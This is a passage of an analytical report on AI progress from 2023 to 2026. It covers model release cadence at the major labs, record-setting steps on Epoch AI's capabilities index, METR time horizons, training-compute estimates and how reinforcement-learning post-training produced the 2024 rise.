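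Whether releases appear to speed up can depend on which models are counted. According to 新智元, Anthropic released a model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days after that. Anthropic's notes list six new models in the first half and three more by 22 September, an average of one every 30 days and then one every 28, which is almost no change. Getting the 46-day figure requires leaving out two cheaper models, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

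The last row of the table is the most relevant to the question about jumps because it counts only releases that raised the public frontier. After GPT-4 in March 2023, no model in Epoch AI's data did so for almost a year. Six releases then set records in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in 2026 up to mid-August. By this count, the speed-up happened in 2024 and had stopped by 2026, while the total number of releases kept climbing. The count is rough because some records were set by margins too narrow to be certain, and it ends just before a September with many releases. Still, many of the additional releases since 2025 seem to have been below the frontier.

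### Mollick's claim about AI-assisted research

On 19 June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, suggested using these counts to look for signs that AI is improving itself. He argued that if AI can do so even in a very limited way, companies should be releasing AI products and models more and more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI, "but not for any other labs".

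The next day, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked the claim against release dates. It found 13 major releases by Anthropic since the start of 2023, 11 by OpenAI, 8 by Google, 7 by Meta and 5 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because these totals can only go up, it also plotted each company's model releases over the latest four quarters. Anthropic had six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled over the whole period and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while Google's had been flat until a burst in the spring of 2026.

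That supports Mollick only slightly, because Google was one release behind OpenAI and a single disputed model could close that gap. SwiftAlerts said it left out point releases, yet its list of major models includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are point releases by name. Its total for OpenAI and Anthropic was 24, while the chart that spread in September had 42. Three more months of releases explain only about a third of the difference.

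The zero for Meta is wrong. The analysis covered Meta's Llama models, which stopped with Llama 4 in April 2025, and missed Muse Spark, the model with which Meta returned to frontier competition in April 2026. Epoch AI's data includes Muse Spark.

The claim has also become outdated since June, because a faster release schedule no longer sets OpenAI and Anthropic apart. The gap between Google's main releases was 89 days in the spring, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash. The next six gaps were 63, 23, 20, 41, 15 and 21 days. Meta waited 92 days before it updated Muse Spark, then released two more updates at intervals of 27 and 28 days.

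This is consistent with AI speeding up research, since Google and Meta can use AI to build AI too. But it makes release dates nearly useless as evidence, because the same pattern would appear if every company had just decided to keep up with the others. SwiftAlerts called cadence "a proxy, not proof", since more money or better management could also steepen the curve.

### Why companies release more often

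A developer can increase its number of releases without training another model by releasing the same one under more than one name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

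Updating an existing model is also quicker than building a new one. Noah Faro, technical lead at the AI finance company Farsight, said of the releases in the first week of September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was a new model, but most of what Anthropic, Meta and Google released built on models they already had (IT之家, *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显*, 2026, a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting). Companies also run several such projects at once. When Axios asked about the release of GPT-5.2, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said "We work on multiple iterations of models at a time" (quoted in Briefly, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*).

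Many of these extra releases lower the price of a capability that customers could already buy. Anthropic described Opus 5 as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price, and Opus 5.5 as matching Fable 5.1 on most work. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. These releases don't advance the frontier, but they can matter a great deal to society because far more people will use them.

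Competition affects the timing. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1. 9to5Mac described GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini. Simo partly disagreed, saying in eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* that the extra resources had helped but were not why the model came out that week.

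Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that developers are competing for their customers' budgets and want to show that they innovate at least as fast as anyone else. He thought it was no coincidence that so many had chosen the same week in September. According to Faro, companies can partly work out a rival's plans from how much cloud computing power is available, because they all rent it from the same few suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI had another reason to keep attracting attention, since both were preparing to go public.

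Prices show the same pressure. With Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its best generally available model to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.) Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Analysts also judge companies by how quickly they release models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) remarked that OpenAI had fallen off the "breakneck pace" of its rivals, as if this were a weakness.

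It is harder to tell how much AI's own contribution to research sped up releases. Anthropic estimated that Claude could independently lead less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026, but 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August, according to 新智元. At OpenAI, AI agents were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as human researchers by mid-August. These figures make it plausible that AI shortened the gaps between releases in the second half of 2026. AI can't explain much of the earlier acceleration, including most of what Mollick had noticed, because that began when AI could lead almost none of the work. But AI tools were already helping engineers write code, so they probably had some effect.

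Sam Altman told CNBC that everyone was speeding up in September partly because they had all come back from their summer holidays.

### The interruptions of 2026

Companies did not always choose their own dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this class. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June and restored both on 1 July.

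The US Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. An executive order that same month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concluded that the government had in practice created a licensing system.

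The public frontier was therefore lower for 19 days, though only slightly by overall score, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Iterative deployment assumes that people keep the access they gain and learn from it, but these users lost access after three days. A count of releases would not show this. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on 30 June, while its two best models were still unavailable, so by that count June looks like one of its busier months.

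The government also affected OpenAI's schedule by asking it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model in stages, and it began to reach paying ChatGPT users only on 9 July, according to the company's notes.

Releases of frontier models slowed in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release, and OpenAI had paused some of its training. Siegler also listed less flattering explanations. The companies might want to cut spending before selling shares or to hinder smaller rivals, or they might have run out of computing power.

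Other companies kept releasing models during the lull. Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google and DeepSeek all released models in the first two weeks of August, but none scored as high as Fable 5 had in June.

Four companies released models in the first three days of September 2026: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the 1st, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Even then, only a limited set of organisations got access at first. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day.

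OpenAI seemed to be releasing more models than ever in autumn 2026, with Sol, Luna and Terra models alongside Astra, but it was replacing its best model less often. From GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it released a new top model about every 40 days. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the average interval was 69 days. That period included the limits on GPT-5.6, the extra tests for GPT-6 Astra and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. If capability grows at a steady 14 points a year, the longer interval alone raises the average gain per release from about 1.5 points to 2.6.

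## Benchmark evidence: how large each public step has been

The release calendar shows when the public frontier could have moved. Researchers measure how far it moved each time using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short period, because models of different ability all score 0% when it is too hard for them and 100% when it is too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by combining about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale covering about 200 models. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating.

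### How the index turns many tests into one score

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners sometimes need to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

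A generation-scale jump of 13 points is enough to take a model from failing most of ARC-AGI to solving most of it. A 2-point step in the middle of the range adds about ten percentage points to the score.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These two anchors have no error range, and every other model's error range is relative to them. A single score has no meaning on its own, but Epoch AI intends equal differences between scores to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

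### Seventeen steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

The table shows every model that set a record in Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Release | Model | Score | 90% range | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 |
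| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | anchor | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | anchor | 2.5 |
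| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

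GPT-5 scored 23.8 points more than GPT-4, and the public frontier covered that distance in ten very uneven steps over 29 months. In the year after GPT-4, the frontier rose by only 0.3 points. Then o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, together added 12.7 points in autumn 2024, more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The eleven steps since o1 have added 1.8 points each on average, and none has added more than 3.2.

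No single step since GPT-4 was a generation-scale jump, and the largest was about half that size. This is good evidence that each public step has been fairly small, at least since the end of 2024.

The autumn of 2024 is also the clearest example of an early release making a jump smaller. OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1 in September, three months before the full o1. Its best model without o1-style reasoning, the November version of GPT-4o, scored 129.4. If OpenAI had released only the full o1, its customers would have seen a single step of 13.3 points. The public frontier would have risen by only about 7.5 points, because Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 135.2, six days before the full o1. The September release split OpenAI's jump into two steps, each still bigger than any the company has made since.

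### How much a single step can be trusted

Most of the steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Only o1-mini and o1 have 90% ranges entirely above the previous record holder's. Two models with overlapping ranges may still differ in capability, but nobody can be confident about a gain of a point or two. The total gain over several steps is much more certain. The range for Fable 5 starts at 159.3, more than 9 points above GPT-5.

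The size of each step also depends on which versions are counted. OpenAI's Pro models, which are separate, more expensive versions, set several of the records. Fable 5 has only a small lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, but it leads the standard GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7, by 3.8 points.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data, because it re-estimates all of them together. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in an earlier version of the index, but GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1 in the September version. The size of a step is therefore meaningful only if both scores come from the same version.

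The 13-point yardstick has this problem too. It comes from comparing the original GPT-4 with a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which scored 113.0, because the September data leaves out models released before 2023. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, only 9 points above that version of GPT-3.5. The earlier version of the index included the original GPT-3.5, which scored just 7.2 points below GPT-4. In that version, the gap between o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly as large, with o1-mini 6.4 points ahead.

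Thirteen points is therefore a demanding standard. Under a looser one, o1-mini could count as a generation-scale jump, but no record since o1 comes close to meeting either standard.

### The same release can be a small step or a huge one

GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, the previous record holder. It scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5, the OpenAI model with the next-highest version number, which had come out less than six months earlier. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier usually gained about that much in a year. The step was small only for people who had used the releases in between. Someone who had used only GPT-4o until GPT-5 came out would have seen a rise of about 21 points, far more than the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

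Individual companies have also taken larger steps than the public frontier has. Since September 2024, OpenAI's largest step over its own previous best has been 7.6 points, from GPT-4o to o1-mini. Anthropic's has been 7.5, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model. Google's has been 8.4, from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta made a generation-scale jump. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, and Meta's next frontier model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 a year later, a gain of 19.5 points. The staircase model predicts this kind of jump after a year without releases. Few people had reason to be shocked, though, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 158.6.

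### Whether progress has sped up

Small steps could still add up to faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this on four measures: the index itself, METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score based on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. METR, a non-profit research organisation, estimates the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time.

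The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepened gradually, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers tested the curves on data they had held back. For the index, they first fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and checked how well it predicted the scores of models released over the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process.

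Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures, and separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off rise in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In Epoch AI's September update, reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the index and other models gained 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. By this estimate, the one-off rise was 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

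WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its data best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that recent training had not focused on working under such limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

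It's less certain that the rise was a true jump. Several of the smoothly steepening curves also predicted each individual measure well. The earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. A fit that allows a bend but no jump could easily produce a date that early, because the line has to start climbing before the jump to pass near the points after it. There are too few records on either side to fully distinguish a sudden rise from a short, steep climb.

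The public frontier can also rise at a constant rate while one company speeds up. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Fable 5. This roughly agrees with METR's finding, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed. The change is hardly visible in the public record because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI for most of that time.

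### How a busier calendar distorts the measurements

Epoch AI repeated its analysis with the data prepared in four ways. In one, it drew a straight line between each record score and the next to get a value for every day, even though no public model had those in-between scores. It did this to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

For example, suppose a company's models improve steadily by 14 points a year. If it releases once a year, the public frontier is on average 7 points below where it would be with continuous releases. With monthly releases, it is about 0.6 points below. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore raises the average public frontier by about 6.4 points, even though the company makes progress no faster. The public gets better models sooner, but someone who measured only the public frontier during the switch would conclude that research had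 sped up.

Drawing lines between the records removes this effect, because the records lie on the same steady upward line whether the company releases monthly or yearly. It also keeps months with many releases from counting more than months with few. The method is well suited to measuring speed, but it would hide any jump. For example, it spreads o1-mini's 6.6-point step evenly over 84 days.

Smaller steps don't necessarily mean smoother progress, because step size also depends on how often models are released. Between o1 in December 2024 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier rose by 19.8 points in eleven steps, the largest of them 3.2 points. If developers had released only the record-setting models at half-year intervals (o1, o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Fable 5), the same progress would have appeared as steps of 4.8, 7.6 and 7.4 points. With a year between releases, the step from o1 to GPT-5.2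 Pro would have been 12.4 points, close to a generation-scale jump.

A new record came every 49 days on average during this period. At that pace, steady progress of 14 points a year would produce steps of about 1.9 points, close to the actual average of 1.8 since o1. These small steps show that the release schedule is doing what OpenAI hopes it will do for the public, but they are weak evidence of whether progress inside each company was steady.

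More releases also produce more records by chance. Suppose ten equally capable models come out one after another, and each score has a 90% range of ±3 points, which is typical of recent models. If the errors are independent, about two of the nine later models will set a new record, and the final record will be nearly 3 points too high on average. The true effect is probably smaller because the models share many benchmarks, and so many of the same errors. Still, a small record like GPT-5 Pro's, which was only 0.3 points above GPT-5, is weak evidence of progress.

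### Measuring models by the length of their tasks

METR's time horizons are easier to picture than points on an index. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, since AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model about six times per task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

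log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β describe the model. The horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which p is one half. Actual results are less regular than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

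Successive records in 2025 were close together on this measure too. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. Grok 4's horizon was thus 20% longer than o3's, and GPT-5's was 25% longer than Grok 4's. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a generation-scale jump of 13 points would make the horizon about six times as long.

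But equal multiples are not always equally large gains. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They suggested that a model that moved from 4 minutes to 15 might have improved very little. An apparent jump in that range on METR's chart could be mostly a quirk of the tasks.

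The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times to the calculation, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

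METR doesn't measure every model. Leaving one out merges two steps into one, which can make the steps look larger than they were. In May 2026, METR's list of models without a published horizon included GPT-5.5, whose Pro version held the record on Epoch AI's index at the time.

### METR's November 2026 report

Horizons have been doubling faster over time. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025, and commented that this progress had come without any very large jumps. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). Horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for the best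 public models.

At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a new record comes every 55 days, each record-setting model can handle tasks about 40% longer than the last one could. At the old doubling time of 196 days, the increase over the same 55 days would have been only about 20%. Records have not become frequent enough since 2024 to offset the faster growth.

Models have become harder to measure as they have improved. METR's previous task set could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours because it had too few tasks that the newest models failed. This makes jumps hard to detect, since a model that solves nearly every task will score about the same whether it is slightly or much better than the last one. The new report uses longer and harder tasks, so its 27-hour horizon is not directly comparable with horizons from the older set.

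The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, but their judgment was weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

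### The scores since June, and what they leave out

Fable 5 still held the record in mid-August 2026, with Opus 5 closest behind it by 0.9 points. In the nine weeks since Fable 5's release, the trend line had risen to 2 points above its score, so the next record was likely to be a larger step than usual. Epoch AI's 90% range for a record set on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, was 162.0 to 170.8, which would be a step of between zero and about 8 points.

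*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places both models at the top of the index by November. The mid-November trend line was at about 168, some 6 points above Fable 5. At least three new top models came out between September and November, so a frontier that stayed on the trend could have gained those 6 points in small steps.

Hong also tested these two models and four others on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap using data from inside AI companies. He compared the horizons at which models should succeed 80% of the time, estimated from their scores on Epoch AI's index, with what the companies had measured in their own work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

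Part of that gap is expected. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that its horizons describe the work of a newcomer rather than someone who knows the project. But the gap makes it harder to say how large a step feels to users. A 3-point step might change very little in an office, or it might finally make a model reliable enough for some job. Companies can also train for particular benchmarks, which raises a model's score without improving it equally at everything else.

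Public benchmarks are also slow to reveal a change in the speed of progress inside a company. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in speed within two to three months. But outsiders can't test a model until its release. If companies release models three months after finishing them, outsiders wouldn't detect the doubling until five or six months after it began.

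## Training evidence: whether progress inside the companies comes in lumps

Outsiders can't score a model before its release, but they can estimate the computing used to train it. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, and researchers can work out much of this from satellite images of data centres, chip rental prices and remarks by the companies' engineers. These estimates help check the smooth benchmark record because they show when a company could have made a large gain, even if it never released that gain all at once.

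### Training compute by generation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final run that produced a model, not counting experiments. OpenAI stopped publishing this number after GPT-3, so the figures for later models are estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
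| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ by one estimate, 1 to 6 × 10²⁶ by another |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no figure, but very likely less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no figure, but OpenAI's largest run at that date |

Epoch AI lists the lower figure for GPT-4.5 but marks it as imprecise. The higher range follows from a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, in which Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, the total is between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The higher range is more believable because Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips and dates than about the number of operations.

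GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that compute usually increased around 100-fold with each whole-number generation, and that GPT-5 was the first exception. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to stay on the trend. At the same chip speed, that would take about 320,000 H100s running for three months.

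There is little public evidence for 2026. In July, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 newer chips, according to Axios, but did not disclose for how long. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run would add about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations a month and could pass Grok 4 in two months. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so not all of that compute went into the base model.

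### Why base models arrive all at once

A company plans a pretraining run around the computers it will have. GPT-4.5 was meant to be a tenfold step up, but no single cluster was big enough to train it. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company had to change its training software to spread the run over several clusters (quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model). The run probably lasted from May to September 2024 and produced one base model.

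Computing capacity also grows in lumps. Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reported plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next. Three sites became the world's largest AI data centre in quick succession. After that, Epoch AI expected nobody to build one meaningfully larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to a copy of its posts in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

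Companies probably build up know-how more evenly than hardware, because most research compute goes into experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute at all three companies it could check. For GPT-4.5's final run, the middle of Epoch's ranges for chips, days and rental price gives a cost of $400 million to $500 million, at most a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

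Post-training starts from an existing base model, so a company can repeat it every few weeks with better data or a new method. It also used to take much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's o-series reasoning models took 1% to 30% of the compute used to train their base models. A company can therefore release a year of point updates from a single pretraining run.

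That advantage may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies can scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a process that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, though Epoch AI doubted in September 2025 that such growth could last much more than a year. Reinforcement learning at that scale needs long, planned runs of its own, such as the one OpenAI put on hold in August 2026.

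Outside observers believe that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first new base model since GPT-4.5. If they are right, a new base model brought the largest record-setting step since o1, but it was only 3.2 points.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about five months after its pretraining probably ended, and charged developers 15 times as much for input as for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, 8.3 points above the latest GPT-4o but 5 points below o1, which had already been on sale for two months. It beat the previous best model without reasoning training, a Google model, by only 1.8 points. GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 less than seven weeks later.

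The big run did produce a lump, an 8.3-point gain that is larger than any step in the public record since GPT-4. Hardly anyone noticed it because models built with another method were already ahead. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster".

Six months later, GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5 with less compute in its final run. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute than pretraining. Until 2024, companies typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Reasoning techniques then allowed them to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs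 as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. The tenfold saving is approximate and depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the spare computing power for experiments, which are slower on a larger model. It also thinks competition from Anthropic put OpenAI under pressure not to wait. GPT-5 probably still cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included.

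Someone who tracked only data centres would have expected a large jump from the wrong release. Compute is a poor predictor of how much a single release will improve on the last one when companies are also changing how they use that compute.

For a while OpenAI had a very large base model and a powerful new kind of post-training but had not fully combined them, which left something like an overhang. If the two gains simply added up, which nobody has shown, whoever combined them first would have gained several more points. A sudden rise could therefore come from combining two advances that had each developed gradually.

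### How reinforcement learning produced the 2024 rise

To train reasoning models, companies apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward long written attempts that reach the correct answer. Over many rounds, the model gets better at checking its work and trying another approach when the first one fails. Epoch AI cautions that, within the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their reasoning, and models got more computing time per answer. Extra computing time requires no new training, so a company can raise or lower a finished model's performance by changing how long it may think.

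Post-training had a large effect for the compute involved. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI presumes, post-training accounts for nearly all of the 13.3 points between them, a generation-scale jump without a new base model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 7.5-point gain also seems to have needed little extra compute, since Epoch AI's compute estimates for it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are almost the same.

The clearest case is from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because it published its methods. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model made from the same base, 25 days later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek charted an experimental version's score on a competition mathematics exam during reinforcement learning. The score rose fairly steadily from one training step to the next, from about 16% to over 70%, but the whole run took 198 hours, or just over eight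 days.

A rise can therefore look gradual to the engineers watching it but sudden on any realistic release schedule, because nobody releases a new model every day.

OpenAI's progress towards o1 is harder to date. Its September 2024 announcement of the model included a chart in which mathematics scores rose steadily with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. Ten months earlier, Reuters had reported on an internal project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. Both are consistent with the method maturing over a year or so while individual runs brought quick gains. OpenAI has not published dated scores for its internal models, so it is not known how much of the rise came in the last few runs.

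### Whether single skills appear suddenly

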